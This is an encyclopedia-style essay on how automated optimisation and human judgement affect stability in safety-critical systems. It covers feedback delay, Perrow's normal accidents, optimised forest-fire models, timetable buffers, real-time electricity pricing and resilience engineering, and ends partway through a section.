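# Human authority and automated optimisation in safety-critical systems

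## What it means for automation to destabilise a system

A safety-critical system, such as an airliner, a power grid or a nuclear plant, is one whose failure can kill people or cut off services that lives depend on. Automatic equipment does much of the moment-to-moment work of running these systems, while people set its targets, monitor it and step in when it fails. Engineers, psychologists and sociologists have argued for decades over how to divide that work. Part of the argument concerns optimisation, which means choosing settings or actions to do as well as possible on a stated measure, such as yield, cost or speed. Some think that automating for efficiency uses up the reserves that keep a system steady, and that human operators have to do that job instead. Others think the operators are less steady than the automation. The argument draws on control engineering, the sociology of accidents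 and research into how people work with machines, and "stability" does not have the same meaning in all these fields.

### Feedback, gain, delay and slack

In a feedback loop, a device measures a system's output and uses the measurement to adjust the system's input. A household thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature set on the dial, and turns the heater on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm. Because the thermostat responds to the temperature itself, it can correct for disturbances without anyone having to forecast the weather or count the people in the room.

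A simple thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, so the temperature always wobbles a little around the target. Most industrial controllers adjust their response to the size of the error. Gain is how strongly a controller reacts to a given error, and a high gain corrects the error quickly. Delay causes problems, however. A radiator takes time to warm up, and warm air takes time to reach the sensor, so the controller acts on an old reading. The heater keeps running after the room is warm enough, the temperature overshoots, and the correction in the other direction also arrives late.

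Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, works through a very simple loop of this sort. Let $x$ be the temperature, $r$ the target, $k$ the gain and $\delta$ the delay. The controller changes the temperature at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,[\,r - x(t-\delta)\,]$$

With no delay, the error shrinks smoothly to zero for any positive gain. With a delay, the loop settles only if the product of gain and delay, $k\delta$, is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. Above that limit, each swing is larger than the one before. If a heating and cooling unit shifts the temperature by half a degree per minute for each degree of error, the loop can tolerate a delay of up to about 3.1 minutes. Doubling the gain lowers this to about 1.6 minutes. An engineer who raises the gain to get a faster response therefore also makes the loop less tolerant of delay.

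Whether a swing does harm depends on slack, or margin, which is the spare capacity, time or distance from a limit that absorbs disturbances. A two-degree swing is harmless in a living room but causes an outage in a hall of computers that shut down one degree above their normal temperature. Slack can also be time, such as the minutes in which a person might notice the problem and act.

Engineers met unstable feedback long before they had computers. In the late 1780s Boulton and Watt began fitting their steam engines with a centrifugal governor, a pair of spinning weights that fly outwards as the engine speeds up, closing the throttle. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, describes how friction in the mechanism could cause "hunting", in which the engine's speed continually rose above and fell below the intended level. In 1840 the astronomer George Biddell Airy showed mathematically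 that a feedback device for keeping a telescope on a star could become unstable. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out the conditions under which a model governor would be stable.

Feedback from a person or a machine can also stabilise a system that is unstable by itself. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane needed constant correction from its pilot. In 1914, Elmer Sperry and his son Lawrence demonstrated a gyroscopic device in Paris that made such corrections automatically.

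### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

A thermostat is a single loop with one job, whereas the sociologist Charles Perrow studied what happens when an organisation runs many interconnected parts at once. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he sorted systems along two dimensions, which he later summarised in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001).

One dimension, which he calls interactive complexity, is how the parts affect one another. In a complex system, parts sit close together, share components and feed back on each other, and operators often have to infer the system's state from indirect readings. In a linear system, the parts follow one another in a sequence that people can see and understand. The other dimension is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly reaches others, with little slack and few substitutes in between.

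A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so engineers can understand what broke but may be unable to stop the failure from spreading to other components. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, and a failure halfway along will not interact unexpectedly with another near the end.

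Perrow is concerned with complex, tightly coupled systems, where two or more small failures can combine in a way that no designer foresaw, and the effects spread before anyone understands what is happening. He calls the result a system accident, or a "normal" one, because the design makes it possible, however rare it is. His model case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed, three of which had failed before and the fourth of which was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone, but together they produced readings that were correct and misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

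Perrow counts an accident as a pure system accident only if nobody did anything seriously wrong. He therefore excludes the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters, which he attributes to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. He treats pressure to produce as a separate factor that increases the number of small failures, and so the chance that some of them will combine. A system's complexity and coupling can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible, and Perrow thinks that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have found ways to become more linear or looser.

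Efficiency matters in the theory because tight coupling often improves it, and may be necessary for the most economical operation and the highest throughput. Perrow's example is the American nuclear power industry, which adopted a small naval reactor design and enlarged it for economies of scale, to a size he considered unsafe. Canadian reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving, but far less efficient.

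The theory also presents organisations with a dilemma. Tight coupling calls for central control, because processes run fast in a fixed order and only the top of the organisation can see the state of the whole system. But complexity requires local discretion, because only the operators near the equipment can make sense of an unexpected interaction between small failures. Perrow doubts that a system can be both centralised and decentralised. He found that risky systems mostly erred towards centralisation, though he grants that immediate central responses had their advantages, and he saw no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would make the systems less efficient. Proponents of high reliability theory, a rival school, put more faith in training, learning and a commitment to safety at every level. Automation usually strengthens central control. A computer can follow thousands of readings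 and respond in milliseconds, but a conventional controller can respond only in the ways its designers specified.

### Three meanings of "destabilise"

Someone who says that automation destabilises a system might be making any of three claims.

One meaning is dynamic instability, where deviations keep oscillating or grow instead of dying out. The hunting steam engine and the delayed heating loop with too high a gain are both examples. Control engineers use this meaning, and it is the easiest of the three to test because an engineer can write down the equations or watch the oscillation on a chart.

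Another sense of destabilising a system is making it fragile, so that it performs well under expected disturbances but suffers very large losses under rare or unforeseen ones. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle tie this to optimisation. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they describe systems that design or evolution has made efficient, which withstand the uncertainties they were built for but are hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. They call this behaviour "robust yet fragile" in their later paper *Complexity and robustness* (2002), and treat it as inseparable from the highly structured internal organisation of such systems. A fragile system need not oscillate. For example, a power line running at its limit can carry a steady current until a second line fails.

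The remaining claim is that operators lose control of the system because they no longer understand its state or have no effective way to change it. For example, an airliner may descend smoothly in a mode its pilots did not mean to select. A mode is a state of an automatic system that determines what effect an input has. The descent is stable in the engineer's sense and the aircraft may have plenty of margin left, but the crew does not control where it is going.

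Arguments often shift from one of these to another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a paper on classifying AI risks, does so within a paragraph. It begins with Perrow's theory, moves on to feedback loops and tail risks, and ends with a "highly optimized global supply chain" in which a minor disruption sets off feedback loops, cascading failures (each overloading or disconnecting the next part) and collapse. All of that could happen, but each step needs its own evidence, because a supply chain with no spare stock can fail when one port closes, without any feedback, and one with full warehouses can still swing between glut and shortage if every firm orders using information that is weeks old.

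The remedies also differ, and one can undermine another. Lowering the gain or shortening the delay stops an oscillation. Reducing fragility requires more slack, and confused operators need better displays, better training or a simpler machine. For example, a big storage tank between two stages of a chemical plant adds slack, but a controller downstream then takes longer to detect a change upstream.

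### Final authority and levels of automation

Final authority is the power to prevail when the human's command conflicts with the automation's. Descriptions of how people and computers share control usually start from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It describes degrees of control on a ten-level scale. In the version later writers usually give, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 10 it decides and acts, ignoring the person.

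If the operator is busy, confused or asleep, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The usefulness of a right of veto also depends on how much time and information the operator has.

A single scale cannot show that a system automates some parts of the work heavily and others hardly at all. Later researchers split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The level of automation also does not determine who has final authority. For example, a pilot may be flying by hand, with the autopilot off, in an aircraft with envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within set limits of speed, angle and load. The pilot steers for most of the flight, but the software overrides the pilot at those limits, and whether it should has long been disputed.

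The idea of levels has since spread beyond submarines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it from Sheridan and Verplank through the standard levels of driving automation to AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to take actions in a computer environment. The framework adopts five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, while a consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take direct control. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every action.

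### Automation that optimises and automation that follows a rule

A thermostat holds a temperature that somebody else chose, but it does not optimise anything. *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021), a thesis on industrial control, explains the difference between regulation and optimisation with a bakery. The owner wants bread of a certain quality and quantity at the lowest price. The baker picks the oven's temperature and the baking time. Inside the oven, regulators measure the heat and follow a fixed rule to adjust the power and keep to the baker's setting. Real-time optimisation is the study of the baker's problem: how to combine experience with incoming data to find settings that better serve the owner's aims.

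Regulators and optimisers fail in different ways. A regulator can oscillate, act on false readings from a broken sensor, or apply its rule where it makes no sense. An optimiser can do well on its measure but badly on something the measure leaves out. It is also particularly prone to using up slack, because the cheapest or most productive setting is often right at a limit.

Many famous accidents blamed on automation involved systems that only followed rules and did not optimise anything. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Protective relays can also spread a blackout across a power grid by disconnecting lines when readings cross preset thresholds.

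Optimisation may still have been a cause, because it may have happened outside the controller. Managers may have cut the spare capacity that would have made the relay's action harmless, or designers may have scaled up a reactor to save money, as in Perrow's example. A rule can also result from earlier optimisation, as with a neural network whose settings are fixed after training. So when a system fails, it matters who or what was optimising, when, and for which measure.

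### Three positions

Three positions compete over how much authority people should keep.

One view is that optimisation destabilises tightly coupled systems, whether a manager or a program does it. Optimising for yield, cost or speed uses up the slack that would have absorbed a disturbance and ties the parts together so closely that a local fault can spread.

Another view is that human judgement keeps safety-critical systems stable. Operators notice what designers overlooked and improvise when no rule covers the situation, so they need to keep both the skill and the authority to step in.

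The opposing view is that automation is steadier than people because it reacts faster, does not tire and stays within limits that people exceed. On this view, human intervention is often the disturbance that the system needs protection from.

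## The case that optimisation destabilises tightly coupled systems

The case against optimisation is that it removes slack, which makes a system fragile, and responds quickly to old information, which can make the system oscillate.

### The most efficient point and the breaking point

Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics*, argue that optimisation tends to push certain systems towards instability, including many in transport, logistics and production, because the point of maximum efficiency is often close to the point where performance breaks down, and sometimes coincides with it. In their main example, when a road carries as many cars per hour as it can, traffic sooner or later jams, and the jam lowers the road's capacity during the rush hour, when drivers need it most. They add that optimisation often removes redundancy (spare or duplicate parts)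 and variety among the parts, both of which help a system cope with shocks.

They object to how people usually apply optimisation, not to optimisation in principle. People usually pick a single goal where several matter. The choice of goal is partly arbitrary, and an optimiser could have chosen resilience.

Carlson and Doyle's forest model shows why efficiency and breakdown might lie so close together. The forest is a square grid, 32 cells by 32 in their examples, and each cell either holds a tree or stands empty. A single spark lands somewhere on the grid. If it lands on an empty cell, nothing burns. If it lands on a tree, the fire spreads to the neighbouring trees, then to their neighbours, until it has burnt the whole connected cluster. The yield $Y$ is the share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards. If $\rho$ is the share planted and $\langle f \rangle$ is the average share that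 burns, then

$$Y = \rho - \langle f \rangle$$

Suppose the forester can choose only how many trees to plant, and scatters them at random. At low densities the clusters are small, so almost every extra tree survives. At a density of about 0.59, which physicists call the critical density, the clusters on a large grid join into one that spans the forest. Above that density, most extra trees join this cluster, so a single spark can burn them all. At a density of 0.8, nearly every tree belongs to it. The spark hits the cluster about 80 per cent of the time and then burns about 80 per cent of the grid, so the average loss is about 0.64 and the yield only about 0.16.

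The yield of the random forest is highest at the critical density. A forester who keeps adding trees as long as the yield improves will therefore stop at the edge of collapse, as one would expect from Helbing and Balietti's claim.

### A forest designed around its fires

A forester who can decide about each cell separately does much better. Carlson and Doyle gave this forester a map of where sparks are likely. In their example, most sparks land near one corner, and the probability falls away from there like the tail of a bell curve. One of their procedures starts with bare ground and adds trees one at a time, always in the cell that raises the expected yield most. The yield keeps rising past the critical density and exceeds 0.9. The resulting forest has compact patches of trees separated by lines of empty cells that act as firebreaks. When sparks follow the pattern the forest was designed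 for, the average fire is much smaller than in the random forest at its critical density, even though there are far more trees to burn.

The firebreaks cluster where sparks are likely because every firebreak takes up land that could have held trees. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the best compromise for a version of the model with continuous land in place of cells. Let $s$ be the area of a patch, $p$ the probability of a spark per unit of land there, and $b$ a constant that depends on the width of a firebreak and the shape of the patches. The expected loss per unit of land is

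$$p\,s + \frac{2b}{\sqrt{s}}$$

The first term is the loss from fire, which grows with the size of the patch. The second is the land given up to firebreaks, which shrinks as patches get larger, because large patches have less boundary for their area. The sum is smallest when

$$s = \left(\frac{b}{p}\right)^{2/3}$$

Where sparks are eight times rarer, the best patches are four times larger. The forester is right to put little protection there because sparks rarely land, but the few that do set fire to the largest patches.

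This also explains the distribution of fire sizes. A fire of at least size $s$ can start only where sparks are rare enough for the forester to have left patches that large. When sparks follow a bell curve in two dimensions, the probability of one landing beyond a given contour line is proportional to $p$ on that line. Since $p$ is proportional to $s^{-3/2}$, so is the probability of a fire of at least size $s$. Quadrupling the minimum size therefore makes fires eight times rarer, whatever the starting size. This relationship is called a power law, and it makes very large events much more common than they would be under a bell curve. The optimisation produces the power law from sparks that do not follow one, and Carlson and Doyle found that it does so for several quite different distributions of sparks.

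The designed forest is fragile in two ways that the random one is not. First, it is vulnerable to a change in where the sparks fall. If the forester had expected sparks to fall evenly, the best design would have been a grid of equal patches. But if sparks fall evenly on a forest designed for one dangerous corner, larger fires are more frequent, in proportion to their size. A patch that covers a tenth of the forest is now hit by one spark in ten, even if the forester expected one in a thousand. Moving the sparks makes no difference on average to a random forest, because no part of it has more protection than any other.

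The other weakness is a flaw in the design. If a single tree grows in a firebreak, fire can cross into the next patch, whereas one more tree in a random forest hardly matters. A forester can guard against such flaws, or against several sparks at once, but only by giving up some yield. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly do this by accepting less than the maximum yield.

They also stress that the model does not realistically represent any specific system and has little to do with managing real forests.

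### Timetables, buffers and drift

Carlson and Doyle's forester knows where the sparks will fall and can calculate the best design. Most organisations instead find out how much slack they need by cutting it and watching what happens. Moran, Pijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems*, analyse this process in systems that run to a schedule, such as railways, airlines and just-in-time supply chains, where firms keep almost no stock and rely on parts arriving as needed.

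In their model, each task has to wait for several earlier tasks, and the schedule includes a buffer of spare time $B$. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, writes the delay of task $i$ at the next step as

$$\tau_i(n+1) = \max\bigl(0,\ \max_j \tau_j(n) - B\bigr) + \varepsilon_i(n+1)$$

Here $\tau_j(n)$ are the delays of the tasks that $i$ is waiting for, and $\varepsilon_i$ is any new delay of its own. Suppose a train needs a driver from one incoming service and a conductor from another. The driver arrives six minutes late and the conductor two minutes late, and the timetable allows four minutes to spare. The train then leaves two minutes late, plus any new delay, such as one caused by a stuck door.

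When a task must wait for the slowest of several others, delays add up faster than their average suggests. If each incoming train independently has a 10 per cent chance of being late, a train that waits for two of them has a 19 per cent chance that at least one is late, and a train that waits for ten has a 65 per cent chance. *Timeliness criticality in complex systems* (Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which delays die out if the time buffer between tasks is above a critical size and accumulate without limit if it is below. Near the critical size, delays spread in avalanches of every size, unrelated to the size of the event that started them. The paper reports the same behaviour when the model is run on the structure of real production networks.

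Railways sometimes fail in a similar way. On 3 February 2012, winter weather in the Netherlands caused scattered delays early in the morning. The delays grew worse through the day until staff lost track of the situation and a large part of the network shut down. This does not show that the Dutch timetable had too little slack, since bad weather can also stop a railway that has plenty.

Operators have an incentive to cut buffers towards the critical size. A smaller buffer saves money or lets them carry more passengers every day, and it causes only a few small disruptions as long as it stays above the critical size. Bouchaud describes operators who see this, feel entitled to cut further, and continue until there is a major breakdown. Regulators then impose safeguards, and the process begins again. Moran and colleagues add that competition pushes many firms to cut at the same time, so buffers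 across the whole supply network shrink towards the critical size, although no single firm intended it.

A simple model of cascades shows why the cuts give so little warning. If each failure causes on average $R$ further failures, with $R$ below 1, the average cascade contains $1/(1-R)$ failures. Raising $R$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the average from 2 to 2.5, which a manager might never notice, but raising $R$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the average from 10 to 100. Extrapolating from the first few cuts will therefore badly underestimate the effect of the last one.

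The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had described a similar movement inside organisations in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as moving within a space with three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by asking for it to be done faster and more cheaply, and staff push it away from overload by looking for easier ways to do it. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary. People feel costs and workload every day but often cannot see the accident boundary until they cross it. Extra layers of protection can hide it further, because usually nothing happens when someone disables one of several safeguards.

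In Rasmussen's account, many people in different places adapt sensibly to local pressures, and eventually an ordinary variation in somebody's work sets off an accident. He doubted that adding safety margin would be enough, because the same pressures would use it up again. He recommended making the boundary of safe operation visible and training people to cope near it. His account is qualitative and contains no measurable critical value.

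*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) gives the most recent version of the general claim, that optimisation often drives a complex system to a fragile critical point, where it is most exposed to disruption. Carlson and Doyle's account is different. Their designed forest is well past the critical density, which plays no special role in it. Firebreaks keep the forest safe, and it fails when a firebreak fails or when sparks start landing in different places. The difference matters in practice because a railway close to its critical buffer needs more spare time across the timetable, while a system like the designed forest may need somebody to inspect its barriers and check whether the map of likely sparks is still right.

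### Fast feedback on old information

The second mechanism is a gain that is too high for the delay, which also made the heating loop in the previous section unstable. The effect of several devices acting at once is easier to see in a version that moves in steps.

Let $e(t)$ be the deviation from the target at step $t$, and let a controller with gain $k$ subtract $k$ times the deviation that it measures. With an up-to-date measurement, a gain of 1 is perfect, because the controller subtracts exactly the deviation and the error is gone after one step. Now let the measurement be one step old:

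$$e(t+1) = e(t) - k\,e(t-1)$$

With $k = 1$ and a deviation that has stood at 1 for two steps, the controller brings the deviation to 0. At the next step it is still acting on the old reading of 1, so it subtracts another 1 and overshoots to −1. The deviation runs 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and then repeats indefinitely. The loop settles only if the gain is below 1, whereas without the delay it would settle at any gain below 2.

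A gain of 0.25 looks very safe. The deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.11, and never overshoots. In fact 0.25 is the highest gain at which this loop corrects a deviation without any oscillation, so an engineer who wanted a quick, smooth response from a single device might well choose it. Suppose that five firms each install such a device on the same network, all reading the same delayed measurement. Each device subtracts a quarter of the old deviation, so together they subtract 1.25 times the old deviation. It now runs

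$$1,\ -0.25,\ -1.5,\ -1.19,\ 0.69,\ 2.17,\ 1.31,\ -1.40,\ -3.04,\ \ldots$$

and the swings roughly double every six steps. Every device works as its maker intended and would pass a test on its own. The instability comes from the number of devices connected to the same signal, which no single maker controls. It would disappear if the measurement were up to date, since five devices that subtracted 1.25 times the current deviation would leave −0.25, then 0.06, and so on. It would also disappear if each firm set its gain below 0.2, but a firm that did so alone would have a slower device and hardly affect the total.

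People who act on old information also produce swings like these. Helbing and Balietti mention the beer game, a classroom exercise in which players run a supply chain and their orders typically become unstable. The argument against strong, delayed responses therefore applies to people as well as machines. It is stronger for automation because automatic devices can respond in large numbers, quickly and in the same way.

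### When electricity prices follow demand

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, studied a feedback loop formed by a market. Many economists recommend charging households the current wholesale price of electricity, so that people use less when power is expensive. This should lower peak demand and therefore the cost of the whole system.

In the model, the grid operator sets a new price for each interval, which lasts five minutes in most American regions with such markets. The operator forecasts that demand will be the same as in the last interval and sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit at that level. Consumers see the price before deciding how much to use, and they cut back if it is too high. The operator then forecasts low demand and sets a low price, so consumers use more than the operator expected.

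Whether these swings die out depends on the price elasticities of demand and supply, which are the percentages by which consumption and production change when the price changes by one per cent. If the price is one per cent too high, consumption falls by a percentage equal to the elasticity of demand. The price then has to fall until producers want to supply that much less, and if supply responds only weakly to price, it has to fall a long way. Each swing therefore goes in the opposite direction to the previous one, and its size is that of the previous swing multiplied by the ratio of the elasticity of demand to the elasticity of supply. Roozbehani and colleagues call this ratio the relative price elasticity.

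In their simplest example, neither elasticity varies with price. At each interval, the logarithm of the price moves to the other side of its equilibrium, and its distance from equilibrium is multiplied by that ratio. A price that starts 10 per cent above equilibrium deviates as follows.

| Five-minute intervals | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.0% | +10.0% |
| 1 | −7.3% | −10.8% |
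| 2 | +6.3% | +14.7% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −15.2% |
| 4 | +4.0% | +21.9% |
| 5 | −3.1% | −21.1% |
| 12 | +0.7% | +134% |

Neither market receives an outside shock after the start. After an hour, the first has almost settled, while the price in the second is more than twice its equilibrium value.

Roozbehani and colleagues prove that a market is stable if its highest relative elasticity at any price is below one. Above one, it may or may not be stable. In a variant where part of the demand ignores the price, the highest relative elasticity is 2, and the market can still be stable if the fixed part is large enough. For the same reason, they expect little trouble while only a few customers pay real-time prices, and more once most of them do. In one simulated day, only 7.5 per cent of the usual fixed demand stayed fixed and the rest responded to price. Volatility was about 51 times as high as in a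 market where nobody responded. In another simulated market, with 70 per cent of the fixed demand left and different cost curves, it was 2.3 times as high. Forecasting from better averages of past demand did not help much. When the relative elasticity was above about 1.05, none of the forecasts of this type that they tried made the market stable from every starting point, although some worked for small deviations.

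Everyone in this model optimises. Consumers weigh the value of electricity against its price, producers maximise profit, and the operator minimises the cost of meeting forecast demand. At the equilibrium price, their choices would produce the greatest total benefit. But the market may never reach that price, because the operator does not know how consumers will respond and uses past demand as its forecast. If consumers reported how much they valued electricity, the operator could calculate the equilibrium directly. The problem therefore comes from combining optimisation with a poor forecast, and a designer could change either one. The model also leaves out uncertain generation, such as wind and solar. Roozbehani and colleagues suggest that responsive demand may be useful when supply is volatile enough.

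### What feedback cannot suppress everywhere

There is a limit to how much even a better controller can do to suppress disturbances. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the result in the 1940s, and engineers call it Bode's sensitivity integral. It uses the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback, measured at each frequency, from slow drifts to rapid jitters. For a large class of feedback loops, the logarithms of these ratios add up to zero over all frequencies, so a controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. If the system is unstable without its controller, the sum is positive, which means that amplification must outweigh suppression on this logarithmic scale.

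The loop with one step of delay is an example. At a gain of 0.25, the controller cuts the effect of a disturbance that rises and falls once every 60 steps to 41 per cent of its uncontrolled size, but raises the effect of one that repeats every six steps to 133 per cent. Raising the gain to 0.8 cuts the effect of the slow disturbance to 13 per cent but makes the effect of the faster one five times its uncontrolled size.

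A designer can often choose which frequencies are amplified, and may be able to spread the amplification thinly over those with little disturbance. Someone who tunes a controller to past records will move the amplification to frequencies where those records show few disturbances. Like the designed forest, the resulting system is well protected against familiar disturbances but more sensitive to unfamiliar ones. Bode's result applies to linear systems, whose responses are proportional to their inputs, and it does not imply that feedback does more harm than good.

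Bouchaud describes a further difficulty, which affects people as much as machines. Someone balancing a long stick on a fingertip has to estimate how fast it is falling to correct it, but when the stick is almost upright, its movement reveals very little about this. The better they balance the stick, the worse their estimate becomes, until they make a large error and have to recover. Experiments with people balancing sticks show long calm periods with occasional large swings. Bouchaud suggests that attempts to stabilise an economy might have the same effect, but warns that such analogies may mislead.

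### A forester who fears large fires

Newman and colleagues used the forest model itself to give the best reply to the argument from lost slack. They agree that maximising yield is dangerous, and think Carlson and Doyle understated the problem. Under a power law, disastrous fires are fairly common even if the firebreaks have no gaps and the sparks fall exactly as expected. Newman and colleagues compare the forester to a gambler who always bets to maximise the total return and is certain to be ruined eventually. A gambler who accepts a lower return can avoid ruin altogether.

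Their remedy is to change what the forester maximises. If a fire burns a share $s$ of the forest, the forester values the outcome at

$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the same as maximising yield, and a fire that burns 90 per cent of the forest is 1.8 times as bad as one that burns half of it. With $\alpha = -3$, it is about 143 times as bad. For any negative $\alpha$, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. A forester with a negative $\alpha$ accepts slightly more firebreaks or more small fires to break up the largest patches.

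Reducing the risk of very large fires lowers the average yield only slightly. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield was 0.904 for the forester who maximised yield, 0.900 for $\alpha = -3$ and 0.888 for $\alpha = -5$. The latter two designs lose at most 1.6 percentage points of yield, but they reduce the probability of a fire that destroys everything to zero and make very large fires much rarer. Newman and colleagues call the resulting design "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD, in contrast to Carlson and Doyle's HOT.

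The catastrophic fires result from optimising a measure that treats one fire burning 1,000 trees as no worse than 1,000 fires burning one tree each. Optimisation as such cannot be the cause, because the risk-averse forester is also optimising. Bouchaud similarly concludes that economic policymakers must include resilience in what they try to maximise.

This reply is limited because Newman and colleagues did not test whether their forest copes better with gaps in firebreaks or with a change in where sparks fall, the weaknesses that worried Carlson and Doyle most. They conjecture, plausibly, that it does, because two merged patches are less dangerous if neither was very large. They also say that the loss in yield, which is small in this model, could be larger in others.

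The reply also assumes a single forester who bears all the losses. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided the same grid into equal plots and gave each to an owner who cared only about the trees on that plot. They varied the number of owners from one to 16,384 (one per cell). Each owner gains from planting a tree but ignores the fires it may carry to neighbours. Large fires became more common as the number of owners grew. When planting was free, the total value of the forest fell only a little up to about 256 owners, but was close to zero with 4,096.

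Dividing up the forest had one advantage, which appeared when Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the lightning to a random place. Forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners then suffered noticeably less than the forest with one owner. Owners far from the dangerous corner had built firebreaks to protect themselves from their neighbours, which spread the protection more evenly. A moderate number of separate decision-makers thus provided some slack that a central optimiser would have removed as wasteful, with little loss of total value.

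A risk-averse objective does not by itself prevent the second mechanism. The five devices oscillate because their combined gain is too high for the delay, however risk-averse their owners are. To prevent this, somebody has to know how many devices are connected and either limit their total gain or shorten the delay. An engineer can include such a limit in an optimisation as a constraint, but only if one person or body can see the whole loop and set its rules.

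The claim that optimisation destabilises tightly coupled systems survives only in a narrower form. Optimising is dangerous when the measure leaves out rare, large losses, when the optimiser assumes that the sources of disturbance won't change, or when many parties optimise separately but share the consequences. Defenders of the broader claim can answer that these conditions are normal. Monthly reports show yield and cost but omit disasters that have not happened, and a firm that pays for slack may lose customers to one that does not. This argument is about institutions, so further work on the forest model cannot settle it.

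### What the models predict about real data

Everything so far comes from models, and comparisons with measurements have had mixed results. The most common comparison uses the exponent of the power law, which determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Newman and colleagues derived an exponent of 3/2 for the designed forest in two dimensions. The exponent for real forest fires is about 1/2, so large fires are much more common in reality than in their model. Carlson and Doyle's simulations had given about 1.

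Manning, Carlson and Doyle later explained the disagreement in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. The exponent is 3/2 when firebreaks are plentiful enough to treat as a continuous quantity. When they are scarce, a different version of the model applies, and it gives an exponent of 1/2 in two dimensions. This two-dimensional result agrees well with wildfire data, and the scarce-resource version also fits data on power outages and web file sizes.

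But agreement on an exponent is weak evidence about causes, because critical systems that nobody designed also produce power laws. Carlson and Doyle regard the power law as the least important feature of their optimised forest. They propose a more telling test, which is to rearrange a system slightly or replace a carefully designed part with a more random one. If the system's behaviour changes radically, design probably produced its stability. Nobody can run that test on a national power grid, so the models cannot establish whether optimisation caused a particular event, such as the 2010 flash crash in American share prices or the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. To establish that, an investigator would have to find a margin that somebody had cut for a measured benefit, or a loop whose combined gain was too high for its delay, and show that the failure would have stopped without that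 cut or that loop.

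## The case that human judgement keeps systems stable

People who think that human judgement keeps safety-critical systems stable argue that most such systems depend on someone who can respond when conditions change in ways the design did not anticipate. In Carlson and Doyle's model of an optimised forest, the firebreaks are placed to suit where sparks used to land and cannot move, so the forest burns when sparks start to land somewhere new. A real forest has rangers, who can smell smoke in an unexpected place and cut a new firebreak.

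The arguments that human judgement keeps systems stable come mainly from two overlapping schools. Charles Billings, a physician at NASA, set out the principles of human-centred automation in the 1990s. He argued that pilots are responsible for a flight and so must command it, which they can do only if they are involved and informed. In the 2000s, the systems engineer David Woods and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel helped found resilience engineering, the study of how systems keep working when conditions change.

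In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the anaesthetist Richard Cook argued that complex systems always contain faults and run in a partly broken state because people keep adapting to the faults. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, counted these adaptations among a system's most important safeguards. The usual approach to safety, which Hollnagel calls Safety-I, is to find out what went wrong and remove the cause. Under what he calls Safety-II, investigators also study ordinary work that goes well, because it goes well partly through small adjustments that no procedure prescribes. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues adopted this approach for a NASA study, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019).

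None of these writers denies that people make mistakes. Several also worry about how automation affects the people it leaves in charge, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge did in 1983 when she pointed out that operators who keep only the hardest tasks get little practice at them.

### What people contribute

An automated controller pursues whatever target it has, but a person can notice that the target no longer makes sense. Suppose a program spaces arriving aircraft to fill every landing slot, and a thunderstorm moves across the approach. A human controller can start looking for somewhere else to send the aircraft. Woods calls a system brittle if its performance collapses just beyond the conditions its designers planned for. Someone who changes the goal in time can prevent that collapse, though this does not stop a control loop from oscillating.

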